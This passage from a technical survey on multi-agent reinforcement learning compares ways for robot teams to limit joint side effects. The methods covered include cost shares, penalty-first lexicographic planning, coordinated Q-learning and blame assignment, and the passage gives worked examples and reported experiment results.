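$$\tilde{c}_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,w_{i,t}, \qquad \sum_i w_{i,t} = 1$$

The share $w_{i,t}$ is proportional to how much a small change in agent $i$'s action at time $t$ would alter the margin of the whole run. A differentiable simulator computes these sensitivities by tracing the effect of each change to the end of the run. If the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a cost of 3 becomes 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8. The mean is still 3, so dividing the cost does not change its total. Each agent learns from its own part, but the multiplier depends on the undivided cost, and the cap still applies to the team.

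Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MAPPO, a multi-agent learning algorithm that here pursued only the reward, and with two established algorithms for capped problems. MACPO updates the agents one after another, each within the cost limit, and MAPPO-Lagrangian adds multipliers to MAPPO. With one obstacle in the way, the results over six training runs were:

| Method | Package reached the goal | No violation | Both |
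|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| Equal shares, best variant | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided violations about three times as often as MAPPO, but it was no more likely to both avoid violations and deliver the package. The row for equal shares comes from a test in which Zheng and colleagues kept the same cost formula but assigned every robot the same cost. Those robots avoided the obstacle in three out of four runs and delivered the package in one out of twelve, which supports the researchers' explanation of the deadlock. MACPO failed differently, since its robots neither delivered the package nor avoided the obstacle.

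The advantage shrinks in harder cases. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL delivered without a violation in 3.5% of runs and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between SafeDiSTL's training runs. In a navigation task where four agents had to stay within communication range, the figures were 43.9% and 32.8%. SafeDiSTL's agents broke the connection slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian's but reached the goal much more often.

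In a third task, six regions of a city controlled how many cars they sent through a shared centre. With SafeDiSTL, cars completed 71.4% as many trips as with MAPPO, and the centre spent only 0.3% as much time above its limit. The other two capped methods were about as safe but completed fewer than half as many trips as MAPPO. Splitting the cost equally did at least as well as SafeDiSTL, with 78.6% of MAPPO's trips and 0.5% of its time above the limit. Dividing the cost according to influence therefore can't explain why SafeDiSTL completed more trips than the other two capped methods. A more likely explanation is that SafeDiSTL and the equal-shares variant both charge only for new maxima.

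The shares also measure the size of an agent's influence, not its fault, so a robot that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as large a penalty as one that pushes it towards the obstacle. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) proposes a method, LiRA, that learns the shares that maximise the agents' overall welfare. If two robots contribute equally to blocking a corridor, but one has a 6-step detour and the other a 40-step detour, this criterion favours giving the burden to the robot with the 6-step detour.

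Even when a capped method succeeds, individual runs can still cause harm, because the cap applies to an average. Zheng and colleagues also note that a finite number of training updates does not guarantee that the policy meets the cap. Their agents lost the connection in 45% of the navigation runs. All of the tests were in simulation.

### Ranking the penalty first

Under a penalty-first order, the team first finds the lowest expected penalty it can achieve, then maximises the task reward among the policies that achieve it:

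$$\max_{\pi} V_1^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_N^{\pi}(s_0) \le V_N^*, \qquad V_N^* = \min_{\pi'} V_N^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

*Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) describes this as the usual way to solve lexicographic problems, with the optimum of each objective becoming a constraint on the next. Ranking the penalty first is therefore the same as setting the cap at the lowest achievable penalty, which is 0 when harm is avoidable. If some harm is unavoidable, no plan can meet a cap of 0, but ranking the penalty first still yields a plan.

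In an appendix to their paper, Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of planning a path to a target when an unsafe area lies in between. Risk is the length of the path inside the unsafe area. Minimising risk first and total length second leads around the area. In the paper's example, minimising length plus weighted risk leads through it, because that path is shorter. Minimising length under a cap on risk leads around the area if the cap is 0, but a looser cap allows part of the path to go inside.

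The same comparison works for the corridor with the 40-step detour, if the team may use only deterministic plans:

| Rule | Plan | Steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task first, slack of 2 | both go through | 8 | 10 |
| Combined reward, weight of 1 | both go through | 8 | 10 |
| Combined reward, weight of 4 | one takes the detour | 44 | 0 |
| Cap of 10 | both go through | 8 | 10 |
| Cap of 0 | one takes the detour | 44 | 0 |
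| Penalty first | one takes the detour | 44 | 0 |

Allowing random plans would hardly change the first row. With a slack of 2, one robot could take the detour once in 18 runs, which lowers the expected penalty from 10 to 9.4. A combined reward can also lead to the safe path if the penalty's weight is high enough. Putting the penalty first requires no weight, but for that reason it would lead to the detour even if the penalty were 0.001 or the detour took 40,000 steps.

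A ranking also helps when there are several kinds of harm. Tercan and Prabhu point out that methods for constrained MDPs cannot rank constraints by importance. If a warehouse limits both noise and blocked corridors, and no plan meets both limits, the constrained problem has no solution. With a ranking, the team can meet the more important limit and reduce the other harm as far as that limit allows.

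### When doing nothing is the safest plan

Penalty-first planning can leave a task undone. Suppose the detour has a one-in-a-million chance of blocking someone, which incurs a penalty of 10, while a robot that stays at its starting point blocks nobody. The detour's expected penalty is 0.00001, compared with 0 for standing still, so the team sends one robot through the corridor and leaves the other at the start indefinitely. Without discounting, this plan's task reward is minus infinity, but the planner compares task rewards only between plans with equal penalties.

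This does not happen if some plan finishes the task with no expected penalty, because that plan has the same penalty as standing still and does better on the task. But when outcomes are uncertain, few useful actions have exactly zero probability of harm. In this example, a cap of 0.01, slightly above the minimum, solves the problem by permitting the detour. The cap in effect gives the penalty-first order its own slack, measured in harm instead of steps.

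Current systems that put safety first make a similar concession. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single agent on a fixed set of recorded data, because trying unsafe actions on a real machine could damage it. Training first minimises the expected cost of safety violations, then maximises the reward while a multiplier penalises costs above a budget $\kappa$. The multiplier also keeps the agent from forgetting what it learned in the first phase. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better task performance than earlier capped methods on a standard benchmark. The second phase searches all policies within the budget, not only the safest ones, although the paper calls safety a non-negotiable priority. When the budget is above the minimum expected cost, LexiSafe therefore solves a capped problem and uses the safest policy as a starting point.

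Where training starts may still affect the result. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes a simulated vehicle that first learned to reach its target as safely as possible, then traded safety for lower cost until its safety fell to the required level. The learned routes were conservative, possibly because training started with the safest policy.

### Which order suits which harm

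Saisubramanian and colleagues, who developed the task-first approach, write in their 2020 survey that it is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects because it puts the assigned task first. They conjecture that many side effects fall between the trivial and the safety-critical. For example, a car that splashes pedestrians as it drives through puddles bothers people, but its operator would probably not withdraw it from service. For more serious failures, such as not recognising a construction worker's hand signals, developers typically redesign the model and test it extensively before they deploy it again.

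When harm is safety-critical, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose stopping and redesigning the system instead of using a task-first order. That is often not an option, such as when a hospital depends on its delivery robots every day. In such cases, a penalty-first order or a strict cap makes more sense because the robots can keep working wherever it is safe.

Yang and colleagues defend putting safety first with the example of a car that must avoid collisions, then obey traffic rules, and only then consider fuel or comfort. Few people would dispute that order, since no gain in comfort makes up for a collision. But the argument depends on the harm being severe, so it doesn't apply to every side effect. If all the roads to a destination have puddles, a car that puts avoiding splashes first would never make the trip. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that the right balance in such cases depends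 on how much users will tolerate.

Putting the penalty first also assumes that stopping is safe, which is not true for a robot that stops in an emergency exit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies this order to a system that must put obeying shutdown instructions ahead of helping with any task. Such a rule is harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain, and according to the paper, it is workable only if surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

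Much of the disagreement disappears if the designer ranks avoiding catastrophic harm above the task and avoiding inconvenience below it. A warehouse could put keeping emergency exits clear first, deliveries second and keeping corridors clear third. Someone still has to decide which harms belong in each group, and even a small chance of blocking an exit could keep the robots at a standstill unless the designer sets a tolerance for that risk.

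### An order that changes with the place

The right order of objectives can also vary within one building. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a single-agent planning method in which each context has its own order of objectives. In its warehouse example, a robot's first priority on ordinary floor is quick delivery. On slippery tiles it is avoiding damage from slipping, and in narrow corridors where people work it is avoiding inconvenience to them.

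Changing the order from place to place can trap a robot. Suppose the shortest route leads through a corridor where people work. Outside it, delivery comes first, so the robot enters. Inside, avoiding workers comes first, so it steps back out. It then enters again, and never arrives. Rustagi and colleagues remove such loops in four steps:

1. Solve the problem separately for each context, as if its order applied everywhere, using lexicographic value iteration.
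2. Combine the results into one policy by giving each state the action that its own context prescribes.
3. Check every state for a path to the goal. The algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to the goal and 0 to all other states, so a state whose value stays at 0 has no path.
4. If any state fails the check, recompute the policy for the lowest-priority context involved while keeping the actions of higher-priority contexts fixed. If the loop persists, include the next context up and try again.

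The designer separately ranks the contexts by priority. In the warehouse, slippery tiles come first, ordinary floor second and worker areas last. To resolve the loop at the corridor, the algorithm therefore keeps the robot's behaviour on ordinary floor and recomputes its behaviour in the worker area. If the robot stepped back out, it would only come in again, so going straight through disturbs people least.

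Rustagi and colleagues prove that the method finds a policy without such dead ends if one exists under the given ranking. One may not exist. For example, if standing still is the least harmful action in the top-ranked context, recomputing for the lower-ranked contexts will not move the robot.

They tested the method in simulation on an underwater robot that collects samples near coral, the warehouse robot and a semi-autonomous taxi. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent reached its goal:

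| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wray and colleagues' model, adapted to contexts | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Contextual policies without the loop check | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Contextual policies with the loop check | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with contexts learned from examples | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

The loop check clearly works when the designer specifies the context of every state. On a real wheeled robot in a small indoor warehouse, the version without the check never reached the goal. The results are less encouraging in the last row, where the agent had to infer the contexts from ten expert demonstrations, and they varied widely in the taxi problem. Rustagi and colleagues attribute the failures to wrongly inferred contexts and expect more demonstrations to help.

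The main measure of quality was each method's score on its worst objective, and the contextual method scored highest. This shows that it neglects none of the three objectives, but not that it follows their prescribed order, because a lexicographic ranking permits a low score on the last one.

All of these tests involved one agent. In a team, robots in different contexts could obstruct each other, for instance if one puts speed first and another puts the workers first. Rustagi lists this as future work.

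### An order that the user chooses

Some team planners leave the order of objectives entirely to the user. Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences*, plan routes for several robots that must not collide. In their example, the user ranks human safety first, delivery time second and energy third, which puts avoiding a form of harm before the task.

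Their algorithm, lexicographic conflict-based search (LCBS), first finds the best route for each robot on its own under the user's order. It then looks for the earliest collision. Suppose both robots in the original corridor are due in its single cell at the same moment. LCBS creates two alternatives. Each bars a different robot from that cell at that time and replans that robot's route. LCBS continues with the alternative whose routes have the best combined total under the user's order, and stops at the first one without collisions. In the corridor, one robot waits a step and the team needs 9 steps.

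Rival methods compute a range of Pareto-optimal plans and leave the choice among them until later. On ten standard maps with three objectives and a two-minute limit, LCBS solved some problems with 35 robots, while its rivals solved none with more than 25. It was the only method to solve any problems with four or more objectives, and it solved some with as many as ten. In the reported examples where all the methods succeeded, their best plans under the user's order of objectives had the same costs. LCBS is faster because it skips alternatives that the user has already ruled out, so it cannot replace the other methods when the user has not settled on an order.

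LCBS adds up the costs that each robot incurs on its own route, so it cannot represent a joint penalty. A designer could rank human safety first and penalize every robot for entering the corridor, but both robots would then take the 6-step detour, for a total of 12 steps, even though a single robot in the corridor harms nobody. The 9-step plan comes from the collision rule, which allows only one robot in a cell at a time. This rule effectively caps meetings in the corridor at 0, however the user ranks human safety.

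## Whether agents must coordinate to reduce a joint penalty

LCBS keeps two robots apart because one program plans for both, but robots that revise their plans separately can still meet. Suppose each robot in the original corridor has a slack of one step, so it may go at once or wait. Each expects the other to follow its task-only policy and go at once, so both wait, and they meet in the corridor one step later. The penalty is still 10, but the task reward has fallen from −8 to −10, so the team does worse than if neither robot had tried to avoid the harm.

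If both robots then replan at the same moment, each expects the other to wait, so both go immediately, as they first planned. Replanning one at a time solves the problem. Once robot 1 has decided to wait, robot 2 avoids the penalty by going immediately and has no reason to change its plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term miscoordination for failures like the double wait, in which agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it.

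If each robot independently waits with probability $p$, exactly one of them waits with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is at most one half, so the expected penalty is at least 5. A fixed rule that robot 1 waits and robot 2 goes reduces the penalty to 0. The robots must therefore coordinate on who waits, but they can do this before they set off and need not communicate afterwards.

### When an agreement beforehand is not enough

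Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, examine what agents can achieve when each chooses from its own observation $o_i$ alone. The probability of a joint action is then a product:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$$

They prove that in some cooperative problems no such independent policies match the best joint policy. The proof starts with a game in which two agents each pick action 0 or 1, and earn 1 if their actions match. Independent policies can solve this game by always picking action 0, just as fixed roles solve the corridor. The proof therefore adds a hidden state, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and rewards the agents only if both actions match it. A policy with access to the hidden state always earns 1, while independent agents without it earn at most 1/2 on average.

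But a central planner that could not see the hidden state would also earn at most 1/2. The gap in this example comes from the missing information, so letting the two agents choose together would not close it.

Communication helps when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. Suppose each robot has an even chance of starting one step late and knows only about its own delay. The robots can still avoid meeting in the corridor by following fixed rules. Robot 1 waits one step if it is on time and goes at once if it is late, so it always enters at the same moment. Robot 2 goes at once if it is on time and waits one step if it is late, so it enters either one step before robot 1 or one step after. Each robot waits half the time, so the team loses one step on average. Without communication, no rules that always avoid the penalty lose less. If the robots could tell each other about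 their delays, one of them would have to wait only when both were on time or both were late, and the average loss would be half a step.

Gupta and colleagues tested a harder version of this problem. Each of six agents receives a private random number, and the team succeeds only if the two agents with the highest numbers act and the other four do not. Fixed roles are of little use because the right pair changes every time. If every agent acts when its number exceeds a common threshold, the chance that exactly two of the six act is at most

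$$\binom{6}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{3}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{2}{3}\Big)^4 \approx 0.33$$

Established learning methods succeeded in 23% to 45% of trials, and the new method in 95.7%. The new method builds a graph with one node for every action of every agent and passes messages between the nodes before anyone acts. Each node also encodes its agent's observation, so the messages can carry the private numbers. When the researchers removed the links between agents, performance fell to about the level of the established methods. The best established method, DCG, exceeded the 33% bound. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to chance and training effects, but they also describe DCG as allowing messages when agents act, which could also explain the result.

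Another of their results concerns teams that learn the value of joint actions but choose separately. In the example, the joint value is 3 if both agents choose action 0, 2 if both choose action 1, and −1 if they differ. The learned function represents these values exactly, as a term for each agent plus a term for the pair. But each agent's own term favours action 1, so agents that use only their own terms both choose it and get 2 instead of 3. In a side-effect problem, most of the useful information is in the joint terms, so a team that has learned the joint penalty also needs a way to use it when choosing actions.

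### Coordinated lexicographic Q-learning

Choudhury and colleagues provide such a method for their lexicographic Dec-MDP. Coordinated lexicographic Q-learning, or C-LQL, keeps the learning of each task separate and coordinates only on the penalty. Using the model's interaction graph, the robots repeat these steps in a simulator:

1. Each robot $i$ learns Q-values $Q_i^1$ for its own task by ordinary Q-learning, without considering the others.
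2. In its current state, it removes every action whose task Q-value falls short of the best by more than its local slack.
3. It sends the remaining actions to the other members of its groups.
4. The robots jointly choose the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected penalty.
5. They carry out these actions, and each robot updates its task Q-values.
6. For each group, one member, called the delegate, updates a table of penalty Q-values. The other members send it their states and actions.

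The team's penalty Q-value is the sum of the group tables, $Q_N(s,a) = \sum_l Q_l(s_l,a_l)$. After each step, the delegate of group $l$ moves the relevant entry part of the way towards the new evidence:

$$Q_l(s_l,a_l) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_l(s_l,a_l) + \alpha\big[R_l(s_l,a_l) + \gamma\,Q_l(s_l',a_l^*)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an entry that starts at 0 rises to 1 after one penalty of 10 and to 1.9 after a second, assuming the next state adds no further penalty. The symbol $a_l^*$ is the group's part of the best joint action in the next state. The delegate cannot work this out from its own table, because a robot that belongs to two groups can take only one action, and the best choice for one group may be bad for the other.

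The joint choice in the fourth step is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. In such a problem, each agent controls one variable with a finite set of options, each cost depends on a few of the variables, and the agents look for the assignment with the lowest total cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_l Q_l(s_l,a_l), \qquad a_i \in A_{2,i}(s) \text{ for every robot } i$$

Here $A_{2,i}(s)$ is the set of actions still available to robot $i$ after the second step. The published paper has a maximum in this formula, but the workshop version has a minimum, which is needed to keep the penalty non-negative.

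C-LQL solves the problem with the Max-Sum algorithm, in which neighbours exchange messages about penalties. Suppose robot 2 could block one corridor with robot 1 and another with robot 3. Each pair incurs a penalty of 10 if both robots go or both wait. Robot 3 has no slack and must go, so it sends robot 2 a penalty of 10 for going and 0 for waiting. Robot 1 can always do the opposite of robot 2, so it sends a penalty of 0 for either choice. Robot 2 adds up the messages, gets 10 for going and 0 for waiting, and waits. Robot 1 then goes.

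The reduction in computation grows with the number of robots. Twenty robots with five actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions. If they work in a row and only neighbours interact, passing messages from one end to the other requires 25 comparisons for each of the 19 neighbouring pairs, or 475 in all.

In the original corridor, with two identical robots, Max-Sum alone would not prevent the double wait. Each robot would receive a cost of 0 for both options, since the other could always do the opposite, so the messages would not break the tie. The robots would need an additional rule, such as letting the lower-numbered one go first.

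After training, the robots still observe the current states of the others in their groups and solve the joint problem again at every step. This helps when movement is uncertain, because a robot that slips and arrives late can change its neighbour's best action, and a fixed agreement could not account for that. The robots do not have to share their transition or reward models with one another.

### What coordination gained in the experiments

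Choudhury and colleagues tested C-LQL on simulated box-pushing and painting robots. In the box-pushing problem, an action succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes the robot slide sideways. Each robot works in its own area, so the robots cannot collide. The researchers averaged results over five random layouts with five training runs each, and used a discount factor of 0.95.

They compared C-LQL with two methods in which each robot learns alone:

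- Independent lexicographic Q-learning (I-LQL) assumes that an oracle gives every robot its own penalty function. The researchers note that such a function would be hard to obtain in practice, because the harm comes from the interaction.
- No-communication lexicographic Q-learning (NoCom-LQL) divides each penalty that actually occurs equally among the members of the group, and each robot learns from its share.

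With six box-pushing robots, C-LQL removed about 60% of the side effects and NoCom-LQL about 50%, so most of the reduction was possible without coordinated choices. Robots that learn over many episodes can settle into different roles by accident. If robot 2 happens to go immediately more often, robot 1 receives fewer penalties when it waits. Robot 1 then waits more often, which makes going immediately safer for robot 2.

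The clearer advantage of coordination was that the robots gave up less task value. The following table shows how much of their slack the box-pushing robots used, averaged over the team, with the lowest and highest figures for a single robot in brackets.

| Robots | C-LQL | NoCom-LQL | I-LQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1% (0.5–7.1) | 6.6% (0.5–21.6) | 1.0% (0.2–1.9) |
| 5 | 7.3% (5.5–8.7) | 7.5% (0.5–17.0) | 5.2% (2.1–12.9) |
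| 6 | 2.6% (0.7–5.0) | 9.5% (5.2–15.2) | 3.7% (1.5–7.5) |
| 7 | 35.9% (27.5–45.3) | 45.7% (37.5–54.7) | 26.4% (12.5–37.7) |

The slack in this test was 100%, apparently of each robot's task value, so the percentages also measure how much task value the robots lost. With six robots, the team lost almost four times as much task value under NoCom-LQL as under C-LQL, and NoCom-LQL removed fewer side effects. In the team of four, one robot lost 21.6% of its task value under NoCom-LQL, while two others lost less than 1% each. The robots usually lost the least under I-LQL, but C-LQL removed more side effects than either alternative at every team size.

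With five painting robots, C-LQL tended to outperform NoCom-LQL only when the slack, the amount of task value the robots were allowed to give up, exceeded 40%. The robots actually gave up less than 5%, because Choudhury and colleagues derive the local slack from a conservative formula by Wray and colleagues.

The best result was a 90% reduction in side effects with seven robots, but C-LQL used 35.9% of the slack to achieve it, compared with 2.6% for six robots. The seven robots each worked on a 7 by 7 grid instead of a 5 by 5 one, so the difference could be due to the larger team, the larger area, or both.

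The area might matter because of the local slack. If each step has a reward of $-1$, wasting a step with $n$ steps left reduces the task value by $\gamma^n$. A slack equal to the whole value of an $n$-step task gives a local slack of $1-\gamma^n$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the rule therefore allows a robot to waste its first step only if the task takes at least 14 steps. Trips on a larger grid tend to be longer, so more robots would have been allowed to delay.

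Some of the 90% reduction may have come from robots that delayed for a very long time or never delivered their boxes. By the same calculation, a robot that never finished a 24-step task would lose only about 41% of its discounted task value, which is within the range of losses in the seven-robot test. Choudhury and colleagues do not report how many robots finished.

A study that was not about side effects suggests that separate learning can fail much more badly. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) tested agents that had to spread out over several landmarks. Agents that each learned their own additional reward scored −24.20 on average, about the same as ordinary independent learners. MAPPO, which trains the agents centrally but lets them act separately, scored 1.92, so coordination during training may have been enough. But the size of the gap is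 hard to interpret because the standard version of this task never gives a positive reward.

### Limits of the method

Seven robots are few for a warehouse, and the interaction graphs in the tests were simple, since all were trees, meaning graphs without loops. Choudhury and colleagues call some of them sparse and others dense, but any tree connecting four robots has three links, half the six needed when every robot affects every other.

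Loops in the graph make the best joint action much harder to find. Gupta and colleagues explain that the time needed to find it exactly grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree. For general graphs with loops, the problem is NP-hard. If 25 robots with five actions each shared one corridor, an exact solver might have to consider up to $5^{25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$, joint actions. Max-Sum can still run on such a graph, but it may not find the best combination. The team would also have to exchange messages and repeat the optimisation at every step.

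Splitting a large group into pairs would keep the tables small, but it can misrepresent the penalty. For example, three painting robots might share a corridor, with a penalty of 5 whenever two or more are inside. A test in Gupta and colleagues' appendix shows that no choice of pairwise terms can represent this penalty. The test adds the penalties of all combinations with an even number of robots inside and subtracts those with an odd number. Terms for single robots and pairs always cancel in this sum, so a penalty made only of such terms would give 0. Here the three combinations with two robots inside add 15 and the one with all three subtracts 5, which gives 10.

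The designers must supply the graph, so they have to know which robots can cause harm together before the robots learn anything about the penalty. That is reasonable for rooms that share a wall, but harder for robots that move around a warehouse, because a fixed graph must link every pair that could ever meet. Choudhury and colleagues list groups that change over time as future work.

Choosing each robot's slack is also harder in a team. Choudhury and colleagues point out that agents that coordinate may be able to avoid harm that one agent cannot avoid alone, so the single-agent method for calculating the slack does not apply. They tried a range of values instead.

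### Groups that form as agents meet

Later research has replaced the fixed graph with groups based on distance. In *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024), each agent can earn its own reward, for example for reaching a destination, and pairs of agents can incur penalties only when they are within a distance $\mathcal{R}$ of each other. Agents move independently, by at most one unit of distance per step. Agents within a longer visibility range $\mathcal{V}$ of one another can communicate and act as a group, and chains of such agents form larger groups.

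DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, extend this model and prove how little its agents lose by coordinating only with those nearby. Two agents just out of sight can close the distance between them by at most two units per step, so no penalty can arise between them for about

$$c = \Big\lfloor \frac{\mathcal{V}-\mathcal{R}}{2} \Big\rfloor$$

steps. Because of discounting, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^c$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, seeing two cells further lowers the bound by about 5%. DeWeese and Qu acknowledge that the guarantee is loose when agents can see only a short way.

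With short visibility, something close to the double wait can return and repeat forever, which DeWeese and Qu call "penalty jittering". In one of their simulations, two agents approach a central target from opposite sides. Each agent loses 500 for every step on which they are within 20 cells of each other, and they can see only slightly farther than that. When they meet, both back away. Once they are out of sight, each stops taking the other into account and heads for the target again, until they meet at the same distance.

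The proposed remedy is to let agents remember other agents they have seen and estimate those agents' current positions. In this simulation, the policies without memory scored −1,088, and the one with memory scored −202. With memory, both agents reached the target, but only after incurring a penalty at their first encounter. With full visibility, the best plan scored 8.85, because one agent held back from the start and gave the other agent right of way for 20 steps.

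Grouping agents by distance also allowed much larger teams. DeWeese and Qu simulated 100 agents moving through a series of rooms to randomly assigned exits. The number of combinations within a group still grows exponentially with its size, so the simulation used heuristics for large groups, but most groups stayed small. A busy corridor would be a harder test because it brings many agents close together.

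Gupta and colleagues' method avoids searching over joint actions because each agent chooses its own action after the agents exchange messages. In the method's basic form, each action of each agent is a node linked to every other node, so the work grows with the square of the number of agents. Six agents with five actions each have 30 nodes and 900 ordered pairs, and 100 such agents have 500 nodes and 250,000 pairs. That is manageable, but the main coordination tests involved only six agents.

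Both methods maximise a single reward instead of ranking the task first, so a designer who used them to reduce side effects would have to choose a weight for the penalty and would no longer have a limit on each robot's task loss. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rank the task first and split the penalty among the robots according to blame, so that each robot can replan alone.

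## Whether a joint penalty can be split into individual ones

When harm arises only from what several robots do together, no set of individual penalties can reproduce the joint penalty exactly. Suppose each of the two robots in the corridor had its own penalty, $f_1$ or $f_2$, which depended only on whether that robot was in the corridor, and suppose the two always added up to the joint penalty. The joint penalty is 0 unless both robots are inside, so

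$$f_1(\text{in}) + f_2(\text{out}) = 0, \qquad f_1(\text{out}) + f_2(\text{in}) = 0, \qquad f_1(\text{out}) + f_2(\text{out}) = 0$$

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives $f_1(\text{in}) + f_2(\text{in}) = 0$, but the joint penalty with both robots inside is 10.

A robot can be given an exact individual penalty if its partners keep to their policies. Under transition independence, robot 1 cannot influence where robot 2 will be at any step. If robot 1 enters the corridor at a given step, its expected penalty is therefore 10 times the probability that robot 2 is inside at that step. Robot 1 can store this number with its local state and replan alone, but the number becomes wrong as soon as robot 2 changes its plan too.

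Rustagi and Saisubramanian split the penalty because central computation does not scale to large teams and communication is not always feasible. They also consider the distributed optimisation in C-LQL intractable for large problems.

### Blame from altered states

Their algorithm is called RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented it in 2025 at ICRA, a robotics conference. It is part of a four-step procedure:

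1. Each robot computes its task-only policy.
2. A monitor inside the central metareasoner estimates the joint penalty that these policies incur together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance, which the researchers set to zero in their experiments, RECON divides it among the robots according to blame.
4. Each robot solves its own problem again by lexicographic value iteration (LVI), with its task reward first and its individual penalty second.

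Only the second and third steps require information about the whole team. The robots do not need to know one another's policies.

To calculate a robot's blame, RECON compares the actual joint state with counterfactual states that differ only in the dynamic global features that the robot controls, such as the size of its shelf. It considers only states that the team could reach from its starting state. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that changing other features, such as a robot's location, would give no information about the harm that several large shelves cause together.

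The drawback of this choice is that RECON bases blame on a change the robot cannot make. In the warehouse, each robot has to deliver a particular shelf, so it can take another route but cannot switch to a smaller shelf. This makes no difference when two robots block a corridor, because replacing one large shelf with a small one clears the corridor just as well as sending that robot elsewhere.

The calculation has two parts. For each robot $i$ in joint state $s$, RECON computes an intermediate score

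$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big)$$

where $s'$ ranges over the robot's counterfactual states, $R_N^*$ is the highest joint penalty possible in any state, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The difference $R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')$ measures how far the robot could have lowered the penalty. RECON then divides the actual penalty in proportion to the scores:

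$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\; R_N(s)$$

The shares always add up to the joint penalty. In the original corridor, either robot could have reduced the penalty from 10 to 0, so each receives a share of 5.

### A charge for a robot that cannot help

Suppose three robots incur a joint penalty of 10, which is also the maximum. Robots 1 and 2 could each have brought it to 0, and robot 3 could not have lowered it at all. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the scores are

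$$b_1 = b_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 10 - 0) = 10, \qquad b_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 10 - 10) = 5$$

They add up to 25, so robots 1 and 2 each receive $10 \times 10/25 = 4$ and robot 3 receives $10 \times 5/25 = 2$.

Robot 3 is assigned part of the penalty because every robot's score includes the term $R_N^*$. Without it, the scores and the shares would both be 5, 5 and 0. Rustagi and Saisubramanian include the term to keep blame from becoming negative. If a robot already carries the smallest shelf, each of its counterfactual states may have a higher penalty than the actual one, which makes the difference negative. The difference can range from $-R_N^*$ to $R_N^*$, so adding $R_N^*$ and halving the result puts it between 0 and $R_N^*$.

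The researchers say that the formula penalises robots less if they are already doing their best. That is true of robot 3, but its penalty is still half that of a robot that could have removed the harm completely. The effect grows with the size of the team. If 23 of 25 robots could not have lowered the penalty, the formula would assign 0.37 to each of them and 0.74 to each of the other two, so those 23 would receive about 85% of the total penalty.

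The logarithmic penalty in the experiments makes the shares still more equal. With 25 robots, ten of them in one corridor with large shelves, and the earlier values of $\beta_k = 10$ and $\alpha_d = 1$, the joint penalty is 24.0. Any one of the ten could have lowered it by only 0.95. The maximum penalty, with all 25 robots in the corridor, is 32.6. RECON then assigns 0.98 to each robot in the corridor and 0.95 to each robot elsewhere. It still ranks the ten robots above the others, but the size of a robot's share is almost no guide to whether the robot was involved.

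### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Researchers had developed other ways to measure one agent's part in a team result, mostly for rewards. A difference reward compares the team's reward with what it would have been without the agent's contribution. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, replace the agent's action with a default action $c_i$. The same formula for a joint penalty is

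$$D_i = R_N(s,a) - R_N\big(s, \langle a_{-i}, c_i\rangle\big)$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ actually does, so if the agent switches to an action that lowers $D_i$ by 3, the joint penalty also falls by 3. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an individual reward factored if the whole system benefits whenever it rises. According to *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019), difference rewards also remove much of the noise that other agents' actions create, and have worked well in congestion problems.

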